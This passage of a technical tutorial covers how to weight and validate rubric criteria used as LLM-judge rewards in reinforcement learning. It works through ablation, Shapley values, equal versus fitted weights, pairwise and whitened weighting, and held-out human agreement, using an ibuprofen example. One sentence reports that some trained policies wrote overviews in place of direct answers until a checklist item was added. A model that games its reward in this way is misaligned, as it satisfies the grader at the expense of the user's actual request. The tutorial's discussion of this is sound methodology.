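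## How much each criterion should count

Fitting weights by regression takes hundreds of preference pairs. *Ablation* needs fewer, and involves removing one criterion, recomputing the rewards and checking whether they agree more or less with people's preferences. The criterion was helping if agreement falls without it, and was doing harm at its current weight if agreement rises.

Removing a criterion often leaves two answers with the same reward, so the usual measure here is tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. When the human ranking has no ties,

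tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / √(all pairs × pairs with different rewards).

For the ibuprofen question, the readers ranked the answers A, B, D, E, C.

| Rubric | Order by reward | tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 |
| Without C1 (bleeding risk) | A, B = E, C, D | 0.53 |
| Without C2 (warning signs) | A = B, D, C = E | 0.89 |
| Without C3 (alternative) | A, B = D, C, E | 0.74 |
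| Without C4 (plain language) | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 |
| Without C5 (false claim) | A, C, B, D, E | 0.40 |
| Full, with C5 at −8 | A, B, D, E, C | 1.00 |

Removing C5 reduces agreement the most, and doubling its weight makes agreement perfect, so the original penalty of −4 was too small. Doubling the weight also lowers answer C's advantage from −0.22 to −1.15, the lowest in the group, so the training update now pushes hardest against the answer with the false claim.

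C2 should stay in the rubric, even though deleting it raises agreement. Agreement rises because answer C loses the 3 points it earned for listing warning signs, which drops it below D and level with E. The deletion also makes A and B tie, and tau-b penalises ties only lightly (dividing by all ten pairs would give 0.80). Under GRPO, A and B would both have an advantage of 1.16, so the update would no longer favour the answer with the warning signs over the one without them. Answer C ranked too high because C5's penalty was too small to cancel the points C earned elsewhere. Once C5 counts for −8, removing C2 lowers tau-b from 1.00 to 0.95. An ablation therefore measures a criterion's effect only for the current weights and the other criteria in the rubric.

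None of this shows that −8 is the right weight. Any penalty above 7 puts all ten pairs in the readers' order, so 8 fits these answers no better than 80 would. The change was also based on these answers, so confirming it requires held-out data.

### Three ways to remove a criterion

The table shows the effect of dropping a criterion from the sum while keeping the other verdicts unchanged. This needs no new calls to the judge, so a developer can try it on thousands of stored answers in seconds.

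A developer can also delete the criterion from the judge's instructions and grade every answer again. If the judge scores the whole rubric in one call, this may change the other verdicts too, because verdicts in the same reply can influence one another. If the judge gives only an overall score, deleting the criterion and regrading is the only option short of retraining, because there is no separate score for that criterion to leave out of a sum.

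Training a second policy without the criterion takes the most compute of these options. Comparing the two policies then requires an outside test, because rewards from different rubrics aren't comparable.

Dropping a criterion from the sum and dropping it from training can give different estimates of how much it matters. Viswanathan and colleagues added a checklist item requiring a direct, on-topic reply after some policies learned to write an overview of the answer instead. Most answers before training would probably have met that item, so dropping it from the sum would have changed few rankings, but dropping it from training could have brought the overviews back. Conversely, a very demanding criterion may separate the answers of strong models well, but GRPO learns nothing from it if the policy never meets it.

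### Criteria that do the same work

Removing C4, the plain-language criterion, had no effect on agreement because C5 counts against the same answer and has four times the weight. Answer C is the only one with technical language and also the only one with a false claim. C4 does affect agreement once C5 is gone, since removing both lowers tau-b to 0.32, compared with 0.40 for removing C5 alone.

The problem would be plainer if the rubric listed C1 twice in different words, at 5 points each. Removing either copy alone would leave tau-b at 0.60. A developer who trusted that result might delete both copies, and tau-b would fall to 0.53.

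The gains from removing criteria can also overlap. Removing C2 alone raises tau-b by 0.29 and removing C3 alone raises it by 0.14, but removing both raises it by only 0.17.

One remedy is to remove criteria in groups, such as all those about style or all those about warnings. But someone has to choose the groups, and a bad choice can hide the overlap again. *Shapley values*, from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the members of a coalition, don't require groups. The calculation starts with an empty rubric, which has a tau-b of 0 because every answer ties. It adds the criteria one at a time and records how much each changes the agreement. A criterion's Shapley value is its average change over all 120 possible orders.

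| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of tau-b when removed alone | 0.07 | −0.29 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The Shapley values add up to the full rubric's 0.60, apart from rounding, so they divide the agreement among the criteria without counting any of it twice. C4 now gets credit for the agreement it adds when C5 is absent. But it gets more credit than C1, which a pharmacist wouldn't expect, and the regression on these five answers had the same error. Averaging divides the credit between C4 and C5 but doesn't show which one the readers cared about.

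A rubric with 20 criteria has about a million subsets. That is manageable when each subset needs only arithmetic on stored verdicts, and a random sample of orderings of the criteria gives a good estimate. The method would be impractical if each subset needed its own training run.

### Equal weights

Without enough data to estimate weights, the simplest choice is to count every criterion equally. The classic defence comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' predictions with two kinds of formula. One used weights fitted by regression and the other gave every variable the same weight. These are the correlations with the real outcomes for three of his data sets:

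| Prediction | Experts | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 variables) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (90 students, 10 variables) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression weights outperformed equal weights only on the largest data set, which had 78 patients for each variable. Dawes's rule of thumb was to have at least 15 or 20 observations per variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. By that rule, a rubric with 20 criteria would need at least 300 to 400 observations, and probably more, because a choice between two answers carries less information than a grade.

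Equal weights do well because of what Dawes calls a "flat maximum": near the best weights, large changes barely affect the predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Errors in fitted weights can easily reduce accuracy more than using equal weights instead of the best ones would.

The same paper supports separate scoring more generally. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the disease's overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. A language model may have different weaknesses, but experts who write the criteria and let a formula add up the scores are following his advice.

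Dawes's argument for equal weighting has conditions that rubrics don't always meet. Every variable needs the right sign, which a rubric usually supplies by describing each criterion as a virtue or a fault. The variables also need a common scale, which Dawes achieved by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Yes-or-no verdicts all have the same two possible values, but their standard deviations depend on how often the verdict is yes. By his method, a fault found in one answer in a hundred would get about five times the weight of a criterion that half the answers meet.

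The flat maximum also depends on the variables not pulling against each other. For two variables with correlation r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

Suppose two criteria have equal variance, and we compute one total that weights them 2:1 and another that weights them 1:2. The correlation between the two totals is 0.80 if the criteria are uncorrelated, but 0.38 if the criteria have a correlation of −0.6. In the ibuprofen example, the scores for listing warning signs and avoiding the false claim have a correlation of −0.61. Negative correlations like this may be common, since a longer answer can cover more required content but also has more chances to go wrong. Weights matter most in these cases, where a policy can gain on one criterion by losing on another.

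Equal weights still do surprisingly well in the example. With one point per criterion, A gets 5, B gets 4 and the other three get 3, for a tau-b of 0.84. That is higher than the handwritten weights score, but only because C, D and E are tied, so the reward gives the policy no information about which of them is worst.

### Asking a model which criteria matter

Most automatic methods use a language model to rate how important each criterion is. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion, then turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.9 for a pitfall, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. With these weights, two important criteria outweigh an essential one, and so do four optional ones. The model that wrote the rubrics also generated weights directly, and these could be very different. For a question about treating severe acidosis, it gave each essential criterion 5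 points and the pitfall about correcting the acidosis too quickly only 1.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, argue that weighing a whole list at once is too hard for a model, and ask it to compare two criteria at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. For every pair of criteria, a model decides which matters more for the prompt, or that neither does. It sees each pair in both orders.
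2. If the two decisions agree on a winner, the winner gets a fixed ratio over the loser, such as 2 to 1. Otherwise the ratio is 1.
3. The ratios form a square table, and its *principal eigenvector* supplies the weights. To find it, start with equal weights. Replace each criterion's weight with the sum of its ratios, each multiplied by the other criterion's current weight (its ratio to itself is 1). Rescale and repeat until the weights stop changing.
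4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model sees its earlier decisions and reasons and compares every pair again. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

The last step matters because separate comparisons can form a circle. If C1 beats C2, C2 beats C3 and C3 beats C1, no set of weights can satisfy all three comparisons.

Suppose a model ranks the ibuprofen criteria in the same order as the handwritten weights, with C1 first, C5 second, C2 and C3 tied, and C4 last. With a ratio of 2, the weights are 0.33, 0.25, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.11. D now scores above C, and tau-b rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the model instead ranks C5 above C1, C scores lowest and tau-b is 1.00. The model doesn't have to assign points to a false claim, but it has to rank false claims as more important than anything else on the list.

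Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of weights on six sets of answer pairs, using the same criteria and verdicts for each kind. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Test | Equal | Model's own numbers | Importance labels | Whitened | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
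| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

(The labels use the scheme from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Whitened weights come from Recursive Rubric Decomposition.)

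On average, weights from pairwise comparisons beat equal weights by 2.6 points and whitened weights by about 1 point. Asking the model for weights directly gained only 0.2 points. This supports the claim that models are better at ranking criteria than at assigning them numerical weights. So does another test, in which accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights, when the model compared all the pairs in a single reply.

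The lead over the other methods is probably a little too large, because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each test. But the choice of ratio doesn't explain the whole lead, because on the four tests where they varied it, every value they tried from 2 upwards had a higher average than whitened weights.

They also trained three small policies with GRPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with AlpacaEval adjusted for length and Arena-Hard for style:

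| Weights used in training | BiGGen Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.0 | 30.1 | 53.4 |
| Equal | 71.8 | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| Whitened | 72.5 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 73.8 | 37.7 | 58.1 |

On BiGGen Bench, training on the rubric with equal weights added 2.9 points. Switching to pairwise weights added another 2, a gain about two-thirds as large. However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained policies, so some of that gain may come from the policies learning GPT-4.1's priorities.

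The comparisons take a lot of compute for long rubrics. A list of 20 criteria needs 380 calls, or 760 if the model has to revise. GPT-4.1 read between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens per prompt, depending on the test, so 5,000 training prompts would take 200 to 930 million. But the weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so they can be computed once per prompt and reused for every answer the policy writes. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may not know enough to rank criteria in specialised fields such as medicine. For a short list like the five ibuprofen criteria, a pharmacist could do the ranking instead in about a minute.

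### Discounting criteria that agree

Shen and colleagues set weights without asking anyone what matters, by discounting criteria that tend to agree. Their limit on a rubric's chance of picking the wrong answer, which appeared earlier for equal weights, falls as this ratio rises:

signal ratio = (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Here w is the list of weights, and μ measures how strongly each criterion favors the better answer. Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which measures how large the errors are and how much they vary together. The numerator is the combined signal, and the denominator is the combined noise.

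In an example with three equally informative criteria, each has μ = 1 and an error variance of 1. The errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third's error is independent of both. With equal weights, the signal is 3² = 9. The noise is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, where 3 is the sum of the variances and 2 × 0.8 comes from the correlated pair. The ratio of signal to noise is 9 / 4.6 = 1.96.

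The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but estimating μ requires labelled preferences. Shen and colleagues therefore *whiten* the criteria, transforming them into uncorrelated combinations of equal variance, and weight those combinations equally. This gives the original criteria weights of Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a vector of ones.

| Weights | Signal ratio |
|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 1.96 |
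| One of the correlated pair removed: 1, 0, 1 | 2.00 |
| Whitened: 0.745, 0.745, 1 | 2.07 |
| Best possible: 0.556, 0.556, 1 | 2.11 |

With equal weights, keeping both correlated criteria makes the rubric slightly worse than dropping one of them. Whitening recovers most of the available improvement, but that improvement is small. The theoretical upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice, exp(−ratio / 2), falls only from 37.6% to 35.6%. This is another case of Dawes's flat maximum, in which changing the weights near the optimum has little effect on performance. Larger gains require longer lists of criteria that overlap more.

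The experiments are consistent with that explanation. Recursive decomposition normally stops after 15 rejected proposals. Raising that limit to 20 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. With weights assigned by a language model, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 67.1%, so those weights gave little protection against overlap.

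The same model-assigned weights did better than equal weights at judging stored pairs but worse in training. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 80.6% on BiGGen Bench with the model-assigned weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 82.8% with whitened weights. The order was the same for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 68.0%, 68.6% and 71.1%. So even when only the weights change, a better result on stored pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy.

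Whitening has two weaknesses in practice. First, estimating Σ takes many answers. Eight answers to one prompt can't produce an invertible matrix for 20 criteria, and in the ibuprofen example C4 and avoiding C5 have identical verdicts on all five answers, which alone makes the matrix non-invertible. Second, the theory concerns correlated errors, but with unlabelled answers we can measure only correlated verdicts. Two criteria may agree because good answers tend to meet both, and whitening will discount them anyway. It would also treat plain language and the false claim as near-duplicates and discount both, although the readers cared most about the false claim.

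### How the judge changes the weights

A criterion's written weight takes full effect only if the judge scores that criterion correctly. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it, minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by its reward gain.

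Suppose the judge catches 60% of false medical claims and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound answers. With C5 at −4, answers with a false claim lose 2.4 points on average and sound answers lose 0.4. The effective weight is therefore −2, half the written −4. The judge can easily tell whether an answer mentions bleeding, so C1 keeps nearly all of its 5 points. The criteria that are hardest to judge lose the most weight, and C5's weight was already too low.

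Raising the written weight to −16 would restore an average gap of 8, but every false alarm would then take 16 points from a sound answer. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors along with its signal. The same trade-off appears in the paper's experiments with Mistral-7B as the judge, where using the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap cut the share of answer groups in fully correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%.

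The paper also compares equal weights with the official weights of a benchmark called PointRubric, using two judges and five ways of combining scores. The official weights did better in four of the ten comparisons, worse in four and the same in two. This is weakened as evidence against importance weights because the test favors equal weights. The paper defines the correct order of answers by the number of criteria each one meets, which is what equal weights measure, so weighting criteria by their real importance could only make the ranking less accurate by that standard.

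Capping how much any single criterion can contribute gave a more useful result. The paper's method finds a typical low score and a typical high score in each group of answers, and pulls anything more extreme back to those limits. WritingBench tests writing on a scale from 10 to 100. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on it before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the capped ones, averaged over three runs each. The raw scores were log-probability ratios with no upper limit, so capping changed them more than it would change yes-or-no verdicts. The method applies the cap before the weights, so a developer can still make C5 count for more.

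*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that the judge can decide with confidence. It contrasts format and length, which are easy to verify, with tone and helpfulness, which are not. This weighting reduces noise, but it shifts weight in the same direction as the judge's errors do. In the ibuprofen rubric, it would probably favour C1 and reduce C5's weight further. If a criterion is important but hard to judge, a better judge or a more specific criterion would help more than a smaller weight.

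### Why weights sometimes make no difference

In one well-known experiment, weights hardly mattered. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, left out one part of the rubric at a time, and tested the results on another 1,000 prompts. The scores differ between the July 2025 preprint and the later version:

| Rubric used in training | Preprint (%) | Later version (%) |
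|---|---|---|
| Full | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Without importance labels | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| Without pitfalls | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Essential criteria only | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Generic criteria for every prompt | 29.0 | – |

Scores rose slightly when the importance labels were removed. Using criteria written for the prompt mattered far more, raising scores by 8 points, and keeping the less important criteria raised them by about 2.

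Chance could explain the smaller differences. The later version reports 37.2% for the full rubric but lists 35.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same setup, a gap of 1.3 points with nothing removed. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfall criteria that models write seldom catch any.

The labels probably mattered so little mainly because of how the judge used them. These policies were trained on overall scores, so the labels reached the judge only as words beside each criterion. Even without labels, a judge can infer which of "states the bleeding risk" and "uses plain language" matters more. Deleting the labels therefore left the judge to supply its own weights, whereas a fixed sum without weights counts every criterion equally. Yang and colleagues used the same labelling scheme in a fixed sum, where it beat equal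 weights on all six tests, by 1.5 points on average.

How much the weights matter also depends on the rubric. When most criteria describe parts of the same good answer, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and by Dawes's argument almost any positive weights should rank the answers similarly. Yang and colleagues, however, chose tests with many close pairs, where one answer may have the better style and the other the correct content. In one of their illustrations, an answer that names the wrong capital of France wins under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

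## What agreement with held-out preferences shows

The doubled penalty for a false claim still needs a test on answers that played no part in choosing it. Such a test has five steps:

1. Collect prompts like those planned for training, and sample several answers to each from the policy as it stands before training.
2. Have several people judge every answer, and record each person's judgment separately.
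3. Split the data by prompt, so that all the answers to one prompt land in the same part.
4. Use one part to reword criteria, adjust weights and choose a judge.
5. Freeze everything, score the other part once, and report the result with an interval.

### Choosing the answers

The held-out answers should come from the policy because a reward can rank other models' answers well and the policy's own answers badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs. One model, trained only on stored answers by other models, correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs of stored answers but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, correctly ranked 63.0% of the stored pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. A test on stored answers alone would have favored the first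 model, even though it was worse at ranking the policy's answers, which is what the reward has to do in training.

Answers from a single model are also harder to tell apart. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models compare six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges contradicted themselves about three times as often when one model had written all six answers as when six models of very different strength had written one each. People also found the single-model comparisons harder, and took 10.4 minutes over each instead of 7.3.

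In the simulated training runs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), however, accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently predict the outcome of training better than accuracy on a standard mixed set. The quality of the answers mattered more than whether the policy wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs paired a very good answer with a middling one, which fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that a reward most needs to be accurate among the best answers. Wen and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of labelling, collecting more answers per prompt is better than collecting more prompts.

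### Tuning and reporting

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), researchers wrote 27 versions of a marking prompt and tested each on 146 assignments with three language models. For each model, they chose the version with the smallest typical error and used it unchanged in the main evaluation. For Claude and Gemini, that version contained no rubric, but it included how often human markers gave each grade, which helps a judge match the general level of marks. If they had compared only the order of the assignments, they might have chosen a different version.

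The fixed second stage matters because the best result among 27 versions is partly due to luck. Suppose all 27 were equally good, with a true rank correlation of 0.6, and the researchers tried each on 50 answers. If the errors were independent, the best version would typically show a correlation of about 0.77. In practice, all the versions grade the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but measuring how much smaller requires fresh data.

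Fresh data still gives an uncertain result. For a Spearman correlation r measured on n answers, a common approximation first stretches the scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)).

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval. For r = 0.6:

| Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

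With 50 answers, a result of 0.6 could come from a mediocre rubric or a very good one. The five ibuprofen answers have a rho of 0.7, but the confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.98, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to validate the rubric.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but five answers to the same prompt usually aren't. A *bootstrap* avoids this assumption by drawing prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set contains. It then recomputes the correlation using all the answers to those prompts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. To compare two rubrics, a developer should compute the difference between their correlations in each draw, because the same prompts are easy or hard for both rubrics and much of that shared variation cancels.

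### Ties, verdicts and pairs

Two people can apply this procedure to the same data and report very different accuracies, partly because they may count ties differently. With equal weights, the ibuprofen rubric puts seven of the ten pairs in the readers' order and ties the other three. The accuracy is 70% if a tie counts as an error (as Zhang and colleagues count it), 85% if it counts as half right (as Yang and colleagues do), and 100% if the tied pairs are left out.

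Agreement on single criteria and accuracy on pairs measure different things. In the original ibuprofen example, every verdict is correct, but the reward still puts two of the ten pairs in the wrong order because the weights are poor. If the judge wrongly decides that none of the answers uses plain language, it makes four mistakes in 25 verdicts, but the order of the answers doesn't change. A developer therefore needs both measures to detect both the judge's mistakes and the bad weights.

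If the budget covers only one kind of label, verdicts are more useful than preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts are enough to compute which of two answers scores higher under the rubric, but a preference between the answers isn't enough to recover the verdicts. Testing the weights still requires people's overall preferences.

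Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how much of the data a rubric covers. Roy and colleagues therefore count how many prompts each criterion applies to, in the rubric's source dataset and in a different one. A large drop in the second dataset suggests that the rubric reflects something peculiar to the first.

### One prompt at a time, or all together

The choice with the greatest consequences for training is whether to compute the correlation within each prompt or across all answers at once. Suppose people and a judge both score four answers to each of three questions, on a scale from 1 to 12:

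| Question | People's scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with a blood thinner | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Safe dose of paracetamol | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |
| Cleaning a small cut | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 9, 11 |

Over all 12 answers, the squared differences in rank add up to 30, so rho = 1 − 180/1,716 = 0.90. But within each question, they add up to 10, so rho = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The judge's scores reflect only that the policy handles cuts better than drug interactions. Accuracy on pairs also falls, from 86% over all 66 pairs to 50% within questions.

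GRPO measures each reward against the mean of its group, so it uses only comparisons between answers to the same question. Training on these scores would push the model hardest towards the second-worst answer to every question and hardest away from the second-best. The number to report for a GRPO run is therefore the correlation within each question, averaged over questions.

Conversely, scores sometimes rank the answers to each prompt well, but the same score means different things on different prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They graded documents retrieved by a search engine rather than answers written by a language model, but the statistics are the same.

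In their method, a judge reads ten documents at a time and rates them. The method keeps only the differences between the ratings, and fits a score θ to each document so that σ(θ₁ − θ₂) is the probability that the judge prefers document 1 to document 2. Adding 10 to every score for one query would leave all these differences alone, so the scores for separate queries have no common zero. The judge then checks every document against five yes-or-no criteria, which are the same for all queries and range from being on the topic to treating it in depth. A model from educational testing connects the two kinds of judgment:

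probability of meeting a criterion = σ(γ × (τθ + α − β)).

Here β is the criterion's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. All queries share both values, but each query has its own shift α and positive stretch τ. If most documents for one query fail even the easiest criterion, the fit lowers α for that query, which lowers all its scores together.

To test the result, the researchers collected grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. Across all documents at once, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the collection.

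Calibration doesn't change the order of the documents for any single query, because adding a constant to the scores and multiplying them by a positive one preserves their order. GRPO would undo the correction, since shifting or rescaling a group's rewards leaves its advantages unchanged. Calibration helps with other jobs, such as finding the prompts on which a policy does worst or setting one pass mark for a whole dataset.

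The same study illustrates that ranking whole systems is much easier than ranking single items. On two collections graded by assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, the judge put 87.4% and 82.8% of document pairs for the same query in the assessors' order. Schmidt and colleagues also used the judge's scores to compare systems that sort search results. The order matched the assessors' for every pair of systems that differed by a statistically significant amount under the assessors' grades. Averaging over many queries cancels random errors, and leaving out pairs without a significant difference makes the task easier still. A judge that ranks ten chatbots correctly may therefore still be poor at ranking 16 answers from one of them.

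### Current figures

Medicine has the largest collection of results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model graded medical text. In 13 studies that reported a correlation with experts, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Ten of these are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the judge's and experts' scores follow a straight line, and only three are rank correlations. Judges agreed with experts more on clinical skills, where one reached 0.92, than on counselling, where GPT-4o reached 0.48 on a set of subjective safety questions.

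Simple agreement is higher, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%, but it depends on how common each verdict is. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, yet its chance-corrected kappa was 0.59. Agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. A Claude model that checked medical concepts had a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Training changes the material too, because the policy's answers become less like those in the validation set.

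Long answers appear to be much harder to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of reports, surveys, stories and other texts averaging 9,250 tokens, and tested eight judges against them, with and without rubrics and reference material. The average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Rubrics raised the average from 53.3% to 55.7%, but the effect varied a lot by task. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports and fell from 51.6% to 47.6% on comparisons of medical reviews.

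Some of these figures understate how well the judges did. On tasks with pairwise preferences, the researchers counted a judge as right only if it matched the experts exactly, including when the experts called a tie, so a judge that rarely gives ties scores lower than it would under another scoring rule. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2, and later judges may do better. Still, a developer who plans to reward 9,000-token reports shouldn't assume that a judge validated on chat answers will work for them.

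### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A correlation of 0.69 may be poor or close to perfect, depending on how well the people agree. Suppose any two readers' grades have a correlation r, and their errors are independent. A judge that knew every answer's true average grade would then have a correlation with the mean of k readers of

√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

Two readers in the 1961 study of essay marking by Diederich and colleagues had a median correlation of 0.31. At that level of agreement, the ceiling depends heavily on the number of readers:

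| Readers averaged | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.55 would therefore be almost perfect when measured against one reader and clearly deficient against the average of nine. This is the reason to collect several judgments per answer, and also to keep them separate, since r can't be calculated without the individual grades. If the readers belong to different schools of thought, as Diederich and colleagues found, their errors aren't independent, and a high correlation with the average may only mean that the judge's grades match those of the largest school.

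The agreement rate also depends on how researchers combine the experts' verdicts. In one study from the review by Li, Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy because, if two pharmacists disagree about whether an answer uses plain language, either verdict counts as a match.

A fairer standard is whether the judge could take one expert's place. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of this. With three pharmacists, the test would set one aside, compare how well the judge and that pharmacist each match the other two, and then repeat this for each of the others. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the pharmacists. This gives a clear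 rule for replacing people when labelling a fixed set of answers, but it doesn't cover training, which pushes the policy towards answers that the judge overrates.

All these methods assume that each person has one right verdict in mind, but sometimes a careful reader would accept two. If an answer explains the risk simply but uses the word "anticoagulant" once, a pharmacist could reasonably say either that it uses plain language or that it doesn't. When a form forces a choice, some pharmacists will tick one box and some the other, and the judge will lose points for a disagreement that isn't real. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking people to mark every rating they consider reasonable and comparing the judge's ratings with those sets. Schmidt and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. For two of the four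 questions about each document, they let annotators answer "either", which was worth half a grade.

### When judges agree only with one another

Human judgments are expensive, so a developer might try to improve a rubric by studying where several language models disagree. If five judges split on a criterion, its wording is probably unclear, and clearer wording should help. Han and Kim tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026).

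Han and Kim first had Claude Opus 5.5 split existing rubrics into narrow criteria. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied the criteria to a development set, and Han and Kim identified those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude then rewrote these criteria after reading the contested answers and the judges' reasons. It never had access to human labels. For comparison, they also had Claude rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest, using the same instructions.

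Han and Kim used test material of three kinds: news summaries rated by experts, HealthBench answers with physicians' verdicts, and replies from conversations. They set their hypotheses and methods before the evaluation and kept all summaries of the same article in the same part of the data. The evaluation used six versions of each rubric, took 129,770 requests and cost $237. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

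| Material | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

(Brackets give 95% intervals. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rho for the conversations. After a correction for making nine comparisons, only the gain of 0.069 is statistically significant.)

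On the summaries, agreement among the judges clearly rose, from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with the experts did not. Rewriting random criteria had almost no effect on agreement among the judges, so the procedure did find the places where they read the rubric differently. But the versions with random rewrites agreed slightly better with people on all three datasets. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to treat agreement among judges as a substitute for agreement with people.

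Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear criterion has several possible readings, and a model without human labels can't determine which one the experts meant. If it picks the wrong reading and writes it clearly into the criterion, all five judges will make the same mistake. In the ibuprofen rubric, judges might disagree about whether "lists warning signs" requires one sign or two. Changing it to "lists at least one warning sign" would end the disagreement but would be wrong if the pharmacists wanted two.

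The study has limits. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, and the other two were small. On HealthBench, Claude rewrote only five of 34 criteria, covering 15% of the test items. Han and Kim also tested only whether agreement with people changed detectably, not whether it stayed the same. For the summaries, though, the interval allows a gain in agreement with people of at most about 0.02, much less than the gain in agreement among judges. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using disagreement among judges to find the unclear criteria and a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

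### Does better agreement produce a better policy?

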